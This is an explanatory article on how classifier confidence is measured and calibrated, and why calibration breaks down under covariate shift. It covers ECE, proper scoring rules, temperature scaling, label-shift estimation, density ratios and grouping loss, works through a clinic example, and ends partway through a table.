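# Covariate shift and the calibration of classifier confidence

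## A classifier's confidence and how its calibration is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a document, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers also give each class a probability, which people use to decide when to trust the answer. A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct.

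If a classifier labels a photograph of a mole as melanoma with probability 0.9, the right decision about removing the mole may depend on whether nine in ten such labels are correct or only six in ten. Such advice does change decisions. In the survey *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, dermatologists who had misjudged an image that the classifier got right switched to the classifier's answer 46% of the time. But *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that AI assistance could lead pathologists to miss carcinomas, and recommended bringing confidence measurements into the decision. These measurements help only if they match how often the classifier is correct.

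Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs that leaves the relation between input and label the same. After such a change, a classifier's confidence can stop matching its accuracy, even if the two matched on familiar data. Researchers know a good deal about why this happens and how severe it can be, and they have proposed several kinds of remedies, each with its own requirements and ways of failing.

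### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a neural network classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. Logits can be negative or large, so they cannot serve as probabilities as they stand. The softmax function converts them. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k and pₖ is its probability. With three classes and logits (2, 1, 0), the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three would change nothing. A class whose logit is one unit higher than another's is about 2.72 times as probable.

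The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability, 0.67 in the example, is its confidence. Softmax guarantees only that the probabilities are positive and sum to one, not that predictions with confidence 0.67 are right 67% of the time. Checking that requires data with known labels.

### What calibration requires

The usual definition looks at the predicted class alone. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

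P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p

Top-label calibration concerns only the probability given to the predicted class. Full calibration is stricter because it covers the whole list of probabilities. Among all inputs that receive the list (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), for example, 70% must belong to the first class, 20% to the second and 10% to the third. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) warn in their survey *Classifier Calibration* that later authors often overlook how much weaker the top-label version is. The difference matters when a less likely class is the dangerous one. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) imagine a diagnostic system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer. The doctor needs the 10% to be accurate too, but top-label calibration does not check it.

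Calibration is also different from accuracy. If half the pictures in a set show cats and half show dogs, a program that gives every picture a 0.5 probability of showing a cat is perfectly calibrated but, as Kumar and colleagues point out, not very useful. It is also common for a network to be right more often than its predecessors while its probabilities are less well calibrated.

A model can be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong and still be poorly calibrated. The knee X-ray grader in *An explainable ResNet50-BiLSTM-attention framework with spatial token modeling and imbalance-aware learning* had a mean confidence of 0.931 on its correct predictions and 0.642 on its wrong ones. This gap helps a radiologist choose which images to check first. But a model with those averages has an overall mean confidence equal to its accuracy only if it is right about 90% of the time. At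 80% accuracy, it would be overconfident, meaning that its mean confidence would be higher than its accuracy. A model is underconfident when its mean confidence is lower than its accuracy.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Nobody can check a single forecast for calibration, so the standard approach is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the confidence in each bin with how often the predictions came true. Weather forecasters did this long before machine learning. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts (53%) that put the chance between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were too low.

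A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of correct predictions on the vertical axis. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The basic diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may be based on only a few predictions.

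Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n the total. Take 100 predictions. The classifier made 60 of them at confidence 0.9, and 48 of those, or 80%, are right. It made the other 40 at 0.6, and 24 of those, or 60%, are right. The first bin has a gap of 0.1 and the second has none, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Overall the classifier is right 72% of the time with an average confidence of 78%.

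The way the analyst draws the bins can bias the result in either direction. Wide bins hide errors. Suppose one bin holds 50 predictions at 0.81, of which 45 are right, and 50 at 0.89, of which 40 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin shows no gap, although the confidence in each group is off by 0.09. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning can never overstate the true error and may understate it badly. When they recalibrated a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins. Finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

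Narrow bins have the opposite problem. Each holds so few predictions that chance alone produces gaps. If a perfectly calibrated model has 25 predictions at 0.8 in a bin, the gap there will average about 0.06, and because ECE takes absolute values, such gaps do not cancel between bins. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) lists sensitivity to small test sets among ECE's main limitations.

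*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) computed the expected calibration error (ECE) of one model under five binning rules and got values from 0.133 to 0.156. The ranking of the model and its two recalibrated versions was the same under all five. It is therefore safer to use ECE to compare models under one binning rule than to compare absolute values across papers.

### Brier score, log loss and proper scoring rules

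The Brier score and log loss are older measures that don't use bins. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. For one input with several classes it is Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)², where yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Some authors divide this sum by two or by the number of classes, so published values are not always comparable. Log loss, also called negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. For the logits (2, 1, 0), the Brier score is 0.18 and the log loss is 0.41 if the first class is true, compared with 1.33 and 2.41 if the third class is true.

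Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows why. If an event has probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so misstating the probability cannot improve the expected score.

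ECE has no such protection. As Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a classifier that always states how common each class is has perfect calibration but gives no information about the input. Similarly, replacing every confidence in the 100 predictions above with the overall accuracy, 0.72, lowers ECE from 0.06 to zero, but the confidences no longer separate the safer predictions from the riskier ones. The table compares this with a correction that changes 0.9 to 0.8 and leaves 0.6 unchanged. The event is "the prediction is right", and the Brier score uses the single squared difference.

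| Confidences stated | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.198 | 0.596 |
| Flat: 0.72 for all | 0 | 0.202 | 0.593 |
| Corrected: 0.8 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.569 |

The flat and corrected versions have the same ECE, but the corrected one does better on both proper scores. The original confidences do slightly worse than the flat ones on log loss, because each of the twelve wrong predictions at 0.9 incurs a loss of 2.30. They do better than the flat ones on the Brier score, which penalizes confident errors less. Log loss has no upper limit, and it is infinite when a classifier gives the true class a probability of zero. Ovadia and colleagues consider its emphasis on extreme probabilities a drawback. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, prefer log loss because of that emphasis for high-stakes uses, where badly wrong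 extreme probabilities need to be caught.

Ferrer and Ramos go further and argue that calibration metrics should play no part in judging a finished classifier. A somewhat miscalibrated model that separates the classes well can support better decisions than a calibrated one that does not, and a proper score takes both qualities into account. This is a good argument against choosing between models by ECE, but a weaker one when the question is whether a doctor can read a confidence of 0.9 as a nine-in-ten chance. A proper score combines the mismatch between probabilities and frequencies (calibration loss) with the failure to separate the classes (refinement loss). In the first row of the table, the Brier score of 0.198 consists of 0.006 of calibration loss and 0.192 of refinement loss. When inputs get harder, a classifier's Brier score can rise through refinement loss alone, so a separate measure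 of calibration is still useful.

### Temperature scaling

Post-hoc recalibration can reduce calibration loss without retraining the network, because the loss concerns only the probabilities attached to predictions. The most popular method is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one positive number T before applying softmax. With T = 2, the logits (2, 1, 0) become (1, 0.5, 0) and the probabilities change from about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. The order of the classes never changes, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

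To choose T, an engineer needs a calibration set of labelled examples that the network did not see in training. The engineer runs the trained network on them once, keeps the logits, and searches for the T with the lowest average log loss. In the example, raising T from 1 to 2 increases the loss from 0.41 to 0.68 if the first class is true, and reduces it from 2.41 to 1.68 if the third is. Raising T therefore adds a little loss on each correct prediction and removes more on each confident error. An overconfident network makes enough of these errors that its average loss is lowest at a T above 1.

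Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the search is easy because the average loss is a convex function of 1/T and so has no misleading local minima. It has exactly one minimum if the calibration set contains at least one misclassified example. At that minimum, the average loss on the calibration set equals the average loss expected if the rescaled probabilities were correct. If the network makes no errors on the set, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fit drives every confidence towards 100%. On a small calibration set, the network may make no errors by chance, and the fit then makes it overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro mention forbidding values of T below 1 as one safeguard.

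They trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same one-number rescaling to test whether forecasts of yes-or-no events were calibrated. Guo and colleagues made it standard for neural networks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they compared a 5-layer network with a 1998 design to a 110-layer one. The deeper network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for the shallower one. They observed that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident. Temperature scaling cut the deeper network's ECE to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method that fits about 10,000 numbers instead of one, overfitted the 5,000 calibration images and raised the ECE to 25.49%.

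Classifiers are no longer consistently overconfident on familiar data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that several newer image models are underconfident on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. Correcting underconfidence requires a T below 1, which the safeguard against small calibration sets would block.

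### Epistemic and irreducible uncertainty

Rescaling a network's confidence cannot add information that the network has not learned. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, which more data would reduce. Irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty remains even for the best possible model, because inputs that look identical can have different labels. For example, two moles may look the same in a photograph though only one is malignant. Silva Filho and colleagues work through a ten-example case in which a model has a Brier score of 0.71. The best possible model would still score 0.45, and the remaining 0.26 comes from having the wrong model. Perfect recalibration would remove only 0.19 of that 0.26, because the model gives the same probabilities to inputs that differ, and adjusting those probabilities cannot distinguish the inputs. A single softmax output does not show which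 kind of uncertainty is present, so a confidence of 0.5 may reflect an ambiguous image or a network trained on too few similar images.

### One distribution for held-out and future data

ECE, the Brier score, log loss and the fitted T all come from averages over held-out examples. Those averages are informative about future inputs if the held-out and future inputs come from the same distribution. Guo and colleagues explicitly state this assumption for training, validation and test data. Silva Filho and colleagues limit their survey to classifiers deployed in the setting where they were calibrated, apart from changes in class frequencies or the costs of errors. Ferrer and Ramos advise choosing calibration data that resemble the data expected in use, because a mismatch appears to harm calibration more than it harms the ability to separate classes. A T that minimises log loss for one mix of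 inputs may not do so for another, and Ovadia and colleagues found that temperatures fitted on unshifted images did not keep classifiers calibrated on shifted ones.

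## Covariate shift compared with label shift and out-of-distribution inputs

Whether a fitted temperature still suits new data depends on how the new data differ from the old. Let p_s be the training distribution, which produced the data a classifier learned from, and p_t the test distribution, which produces the data it meets later. Each is a joint distribution over inputs x and labels y, and it can be split into two factors in two ways:

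p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Covariate shift means that p(x), how common each input is, differs between training and test, while p(y|x), how probable each label is for a given input, stays the same. "Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable. Label shift means that p(y), how common each class is, differs between training and test, while p(x|y), how inputs vary within a class, stays the same. Some authors call label shift target shift or prior probability shift.

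The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in 2000, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. The paper proposed giving more weight to training examples from regions where test inputs are common. "Internal covariate shift", a phrase from work on batch normalisation (a technique for training deep networks), refers instead to how one layer's inputs change during training as the layers before it learn.

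### The same prevalence from two different shifts

Suppose a clinic screens patients for a disease and records only whether each one is young or old. The risk of disease is 0.1 for young patients and 0.6 for old ones. In the year that supplies the training data, 80% of patients are young. Of every 1,000 patients, 80 young and 120 old ones have the disease, so its prevalence is 0.20.

Then a retirement village opens nearby, and 80% of patients are now old. The risk in each age group hasn't changed, but 20 young and 480 old patients in every 1,000 now have the disease, so prevalence has risen to 0.50. This is covariate shift, in which class frequencies can change a great deal while p(y|x) stays fixed.

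Label shift can produce the same prevalence. In the training year, 60% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones were old. Keep those two proportions and raise prevalence to 0.50. Bayes' rule then gives the risk for an old patient as

0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 0.86

and for a young patient as 0.20 / 0.65 ≈ 0.31.

| | Training | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
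| Share of patients who are old | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Prevalence | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Risk for the young | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Risk for the old | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Share of the ill who are old | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Share of the healthy who are old | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

The clinic cannot tell from its patients' ages alone which shift has happened. Suppose 35% of this year's patients are old and the clinic has no diagnoses yet. If the cause is label shift, prevalence is 0.50. If it is covariate shift, prevalence is 0.65 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.275. Both explanations fit the observed ages perfectly, so the clinic has to choose between them using knowledge of how the data arose.

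### Selection by input and selection by label

Data are often collected in a way that favours some cases over others. A street survey, for example, may miss people with poor mobility, and a survey at a railway station may reach leisure travellers more easily than hurried commuters. Amos Storkey gives these examples in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. The kind of shift depends on which variables influence the selection.

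Suppose a second clinic draws its patients from 1,000 in the clinic's training year, accepting every old patient and one in 16 of the young. It gets 200 old and 50 young patients, of whom 125 are ill. Prevalence is 0.50, and the risk at each age is the same as before. If it instead accepts every ill patient and one in four of the healthy, whatever their age, it gets 200 ill and 200 healthy patients. Of its 140 old patients, 120 are ill, which is the 0.86 in the table. Selection gives covariate shift when it depends only on x and label shift when it depends only on y. When it depends on both, p(y|x) and p(x|y) generally both change.

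In most of the literature, the training set is the selected sample and the test distribution is the whole population. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) restates a 2004 theorem of Zadrozny's for this case. If selection depends only on x, weighting each training example by P(selected) / P(selected | x) makes the expected weighted loss equal to the expected loss in the population. The weights correct only for selection that the inputs explain. If ill people are more willing to join a study than healthy people of the same age, weighting by age does not remove that bias.

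Engineers also select training examples by label on purpose. When one class is very rare, they often discard examples of the common classes until all classes are the same size. A classifier trained on this balanced set overestimates the probability of the rare class when deployed. Storkey notes that its outputs must then be reweighted to correct for the known selection bias, and that practitioners fairly often skip this step, either out of naivety or because the uncorrected classifier seems to perform better.

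### Predicting effects and predicting causes

Where there is no explicit selection, the direction of cause and effect can suggest which kind of shift to expect. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other.

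When x causes y, the mechanism is p(y|x), which should stay the same when the distribution of inputs changes, and this is covariate shift. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of predicting how cells splice genetic sequences. The sequences differ between species, but we can assume the basic splicing machinery is stable. Storkey's example is predicting the risk of lung cancer in five years' time from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but not the risk that goes with a given habit.

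In many other problems, y causes x. For example, a person intends to write a 7, and that intention produces the image the classifier reads. The mechanism is then p(x|y). If sevens become more common, people still write them the same way, but a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7 is now more likely to be a 7. So p(y|x) changes while p(x|y) stays the same, which makes label shift the natural assumption. Schölkopf and colleagues call predicting a cause from its effect anticausal prediction and consider it ubiquitous in machine learning.

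Diagnosis from symptoms is anticausal as well. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. A cough may be weak evidence of pneumonia in normal times and much stronger evidence during an epidemic, even though the disease produces the same cough. In the clinic example, the input is age, which illness does not cause, so covariate shift is the more natural assumption. The label shift in the table would require something like selection by diagnosis.

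This reasoning assumes that no hidden third factor influences both x and y. It also requires knowing which variable is the cause, which data on the two variables cannot reveal without further assumptions. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) accordingly lists covariate shift among the untestable assumptions that contain implicit causal assumptions. Image recognition is anticausal because objects cause photographs, yet researchers usually describe their tests of image classifiers in terms of covariate shift. They could reply that the picture is the cause because a dataset's labels are what annotators wrote down after looking at it, but this holds only if the annotators saw the same picture as the classifier.

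### Estimating and correcting label shift

An engineer who assumes label shift can estimate it from unlabelled test inputs. Lipton and colleagues' Black Box Shift Estimation does this using only a classifier's predictions. Under label shift, the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so the distribution of predictions within each class does too. Any change in how often the classifier predicts a class therefore comes from a change in the class frequencies.

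Suppose a crude classifier flags every old patient as ill. On held-out data from the training year, it flags 60% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. If the new prevalence is π, it will flag a share of 0.6π + 0.1(1 − π). After the label shift, it flags 35% of patients. Setting the formula equal to 0.35 gives π = 0.50, the correct prevalence, whereas counting the flags would give 0.35.

With more classes the calculation becomes a set of linear equations, C w = μ. The entry of C in row i and column j is the share of held-out training examples for which the classifier predicts class i and the truth is class j. The vector μ holds the share of test inputs that the classifier assigns to each class, and the unknown w holds the ratios p_t(y)/p_s(y). For the clinic the equations are

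0.12 w₁ + 0.08 w₀ = 0.35
0.08 w₁ + 0.72 w₀ = 0.65

where 1 stands for ill and 0 for healthy. The solution is w₁ = 2.5 and w₀ = 0.625. Multiplying by the old class frequencies gives the new ones, 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 and 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

Besides label shift itself, the method needs training examples of every class that occurs at test time, and a matrix C that has an inverse. The classifier may be biased, inaccurate or uncalibrated. It does have to separate the classes to some degree, because the estimate becomes unstable otherwise. In the clinic, solving for π means dividing by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes two points in the prevalence. If the classifier flagged 35% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, the same error would become 20 points. Lipton and colleagues proved a general version. With high probability, the squared error of the estimated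 w is at most

(c / σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

for n labelled training examples, m unlabelled test inputs and k classes. Here c is a constant and σ is the smallest eigenvalue of C, which is zero when the classifier cannot tell some classes apart. After submitting the paper they learned that epidemiologists had published a forerunner of the estimator in 1966.

To correct the classifier, an engineer can retrain it with each example weighted by the ratio for its class, as Lipton and colleagues do. The engineer can also leave the model unchanged, multiply each class probability by its ratio and rescale the results to sum to one. For an old patient, the products are 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 and 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.25, so the 0.6 becomes 1.5 / 1.75 ≈ 0.86. This shortcut gives the right answer only if the original 0.6 was calibrated on the training distribution, which was not required for estimating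 the ratios.

The method can be badly wrong if the shift is not label shift. Suppose 35% of patients are old because of covariate shift. The flagged share is again 35%, so the method again estimates a prevalence of 0.50, but the true prevalence is 0.275. Occasionally the error is obvious. After the move to 80% old patients, the equation yields a prevalence of 1.4, which is impossible.

### Changes in the relation between input and label

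Sometimes p(y|x) itself changes, which many authors call concept drift. If a vaccine halves the risk for old patients to 0.3 while the age mix stays at 80% young, prevalence falls from 0.20 to 0.14. The distribution of inputs stays the same, so the clinic can't detect the change from unlabelled data and needs new diagnoses.

A change in measurement has a similar effect. Storkey describes an underlying quantity x₀ that determines the label y, but the classifier receives only a recorded version, x = f(x₀). Examples include prices in a currency eroded by inflation and colours under different lighting. The relation between y and x₀ stays fixed, but when f changes, the same x corresponds to a different x₀, so p(y|x) changes too. Storkey calls this domain shift.

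Leaving out a variable can also turn covariate shift into a change in p(y|x). Suppose the clinic stops recording age. All patients now look the same in the data, and the probability of disease given the record is 0.20 in the training year and 0.50 after the retirement village opens. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) show in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that, in general, if a function z = φ(x) maps different inputs to the same value, p(y|z) can differ between training and test even though p(y|x) does not. Whether a change counts as covariate shift therefore depends on which inputs the classifier receives. Storkey thinks the most common form of dataset shift may be a change in the proportions of data from different sources, such as the factories that make a product. If the source is not recorded and matters to the label, p(y|x) will usually change.

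### Inputs with no correct class

In all these cases, each input still has a correct label among the classes the model knows. Here, an out-of-distribution input is one that belongs to none of those classes, such as a picture of an aeroplane given to a classifier of cats and dogs. Usage varies a good deal. *COOkeD* (2025), which presents a method for detecting such inputs, treats a known class in unfamiliar lighting or style as in-distribution. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies "out-of-distribution" to any change in the joint distribution. *COOkeD* also uses "semantic shift" to mean new classes, while the survey uses it to mean a changed relation between input and label.

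Calibration is undefined when a classifier of cats and dogs is given an image of an aeroplane, because calibration compares confidence with how often predictions are correct, and neither available label is correct. If every such prediction is counted as an error, only a confidence of zero would be calibrated. Softmax cannot produce that, because the largest of k probabilities that sum to one is at least 1/k, which is 0.5 for two classes. On a test set made up entirely of such inputs, ECE under this convention would equal the average confidence and would not measure calibration in the ordinary sense.

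Ovadia and colleagues therefore report how confidence and entropy are distributed on such inputs. Entropy is −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the probability the classifier gives to class k. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest, at ln K, when all K classes are equally probable. For the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, it is 0.83 out of a possible 1.10. A good classifier's predictions should have higher entropy on unknown objects than on familiar ones.

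Researchers also measure how well a score separates familiar inputs from out-of-distribution ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen out-of-distribution one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses both AUROC and FPR95, the percentage of out-of-distribution inputs accepted as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Both metrics depend only on the order of the scores, so they don't measure calibration, and halving every confidence would leave them unchanged.

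A classifier's confidence reflects how clearly one known class beats the others, so low confidence does not necessarily indicate an unknown class, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier of cats and dogs can have low confidence on an ambiguous picture of a cat, and high confidence on an aeroplane that shares the features that separate cats from dogs. Li, Lu and colleagues also trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. A detector that measured how far each image's internal features lay from those of the training classes had an AUROC of 0.537. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

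### The density ratio and the limits of the training data

For known classes under covariate shift, the whole change lies in how common each input is. The density ratio expresses it:

w(x) = p_t(x) / p_s(x)

In the clinic, the ratio w is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 for old patients and 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 for young ones. Because p(y|x) is fixed, weighting the training data by w reproduces any average over the test distribution. For example, the test prevalence is 0.2 × 4 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.50. The ratio is easy to calculate for two age groups but hard to estimate for inputs such as photographs.

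The calculation works only if the training data cover every kind of input that occurs at test time. The support of p_t (the set of inputs where its density is positive) must lie inside the support of p_s. Johansson and colleagues use a somewhat stricter condition, sufficient support, which requires p_s(x) to be at least some fixed positive number wherever test inputs occur. If p_s(x) is positive but tiny, the weights become very large and the estimates very noisy.

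Suppose the clinic begins to admit children, whom it never saw in the training year. Its patients are now 20% young adults, 60% old people and 20% children. If the risk for children is r, prevalence is 0.02 + 0.36 + 0.2r, which can be anything from 0.38 to 0.58. Assuming that p(y|x) is unchanged does not narrow this range, because the training distribution has no value of p(y|child) to carry over. Diagnosing the new children would reveal r, but not whether it had changed, since there is no earlier value to compare it with. No data can check the assumption that p(y|x) is unchanged where the training density is zero.

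Johansson and colleagues give a geometric example in which this uncertainty is total. The inputs are points in a square centred on the origin. All training points lie in the upper left and lower right quarters, and all test points lie in the other two. In training, every upper-left point has label 1 and every lower-right point has label 0. The rules "label 1 if the point is in the upper half" and "label 1 if the point is in the left half" both fit these data perfectly. They disagree on every test point, so if one is always right there, the other is always wrong. Both are compatible with covariate shift, and the labelled training points and unlabelled test points are not enough to determine which is true.

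Gaps like this are more likely when inputs have many features, as Johansson and colleagues note, and a photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixel values. Almost no new photograph appears in the training set. Classifiers can still work because similar images usually have similar labels, but that is a further assumption, and it becomes less reliable as test images resemble the training images less.

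### Blurred and noisy images

Many experiments on calibration under covariate shift use artificially corrupted photographs. In the best-known collection, ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich apply 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur and frost, to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. Each corrupted image keeps the label of its original. Ovadia and colleagues class such corruptions as covariate shift because the true label is still one of the known classes, and Li and colleagues describe them as label-preserving.

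Blurring pictures can change p(y|x), however, even when every picture keeps its label. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 photographs in a training set are so blurred that they show only a grey smudge, and that 8 of the 10 are cats. Now take a test set of 500 cats and 500 dogs and blur every picture into the same smudge. The probability that a smudge is a cat has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5. This is Storkey's change of measurement, with the sharp image as x₀. If the training set had contained no smudges, there would have been no earlier probability to compare with the new one, and calling the change covariate shift would have been a matter of convention.

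Corrupting an image can change which label fits it. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) shows a dog that looks like a black cat at lower contrast, and a handwritten 5 that resembles an 8 once noise fills its gaps. However, the paper's new label probabilities come from a pool of classifiers, so they may partly reflect those classifiers' weaknesses. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, adds synthetic clouds to its classification images but not to its segmentation images, where the model labels each pixel. If cloud is one of the classes, adding a cloud makes the original labels wrong for the pixels it covers.

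*Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) argues, by contrast, that covariate shift should hold at least approximately for the image alterations it studied, such as added black borders, because they can remove relevant features but rarely change the true label. This argument is convincing for mild damage that leaves the object recognisable, but less so for severe damage, which may make the true label impossible to recover from the pixels even if the label itself is unchanged.

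Human performance gives some idea of where that point lies. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), people classified 92.9% of clean images correctly. Their accuracy fell as distortion increased, faster for blur than for noise, but stayed well above that of the networks, even those fine-tuned on distorted images. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, collected about 70,000 judgements of corrupted images from 7,718 people, who saw each image for a fifth of a second. The corruption ranged from none to the complete loss of visual information, and no network matched people over the whole range. Wherever people can still name the object, the image contains enough information to identify it, so missing information doesn't explain a network's mistake.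 At the most severe corruption, nobody could do better than guess, but answers are still scored against the original label.

Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, distinguishes ordinary corruption, which may still leave sufficient evidence, from the removal of evidence, which can lower the accuracy of even the best possible model. Heavy blur, like missing frames, counts as removal of evidence. When Ortiz cut the number of video frames available to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 18 to 6, the model's median stated confidence stayed at 0.9.

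ECE on damaged images still has a clear meaning because every image has a label to score against. In the smudge example, a classifier that gives cats and dogs 0.5 each is calibrated on the test set, whether or not the change counts as covariate shift. Whether it counts does matter for methods that rely on a fixed p(y|x). For example, weighting the training photographs by a density ratio would carry the old 0.8 over to the smudges, and if the training set had no smudges, there would be no relevant examples to weight.

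## Why calibration on the training distribution does not carry over

A classifier that is calibrated on the training distribution can become miscalibrated under covariate shift, even though the relation between input and label stays the same. Calibration only requires each score to match the average true probability over all the inputs that receive it, and a change in the mix of those inputs can change that average. Calibration does carry over if each score is the true probability for its particular input.

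### Averages over level sets

Take a classifier with two classes, 1 for ill and 0 for healthy, and let S = f(X) be the probability of illness that it gives to input X. A level set is the set of all inputs with the same score. The share of ill patients in the level set for score s is

P(Y=1 | S=s) = E[p(y=1|X) | S=s]

The probability of illness among inputs with score s is the average of p(y=1|x) over those inputs, with common inputs counting for more than rare ones. The classifier is calibrated if this average equals s for every score. Covariate shift leaves p(y=1|x) unchanged, but it changes how common each input is among those with score s, so the average may no longer equal s.

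*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns some people a cancer risk of 0.6. Everyone in one half of this group might have cancer, compared with only 20% of the other half, which averages to 60%. Now suppose that the first subgroup grows to three-quarters of the people with that score, while the cancer rate within each subgroup stays the same. Then 80% of the people with that score have cancer, and the score is 20 percentage points too low.

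Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this hidden variation grouping loss. For the Brier score, it is the variance of the true probabilities inside each level set, averaged over the sets. It is the part of the refinement loss that a better model could remove, and ECE does not detect it. They construct a classifier that is perfectly calibrated and as accurate as possible, yet gives every input the wrong probability.

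The grouping loss can't be measured directly because the true probabilities are unknown. But an analyst can divide a level set into regions and compare the frequency of positives in each. If 60% of the inputs with a score of 0.7 are positive in one region and 80% are in another, the classifier is giving the same score to inputs whose true probabilities differ. This comparison gives only a lower bound on the grouping loss, because the probabilities may also vary within each region. Perez-Lebel and colleagues used this method to find grouping loss in pretrained image and language models, notably under distribution shift.

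### Two classifiers for the clinic

In the clinic example, the risk of disease is 0.1 for young patients and 0.6 for old ones, and the share of old patients rises from 20% to 80%. One model, the constant model, ignores age and assigns everyone a risk of 0.2, so it always predicts "healthy" with confidence 0.8. A second model, the age model, assigns a risk of 0.1 to young patients and 0.6 to old ones, so it predicts "healthy" with confidence 0.9 for the young and "ill" with confidence 0.6 for the old.

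| Model | Share of patients who are old | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.20 (training) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Constant | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.340 |
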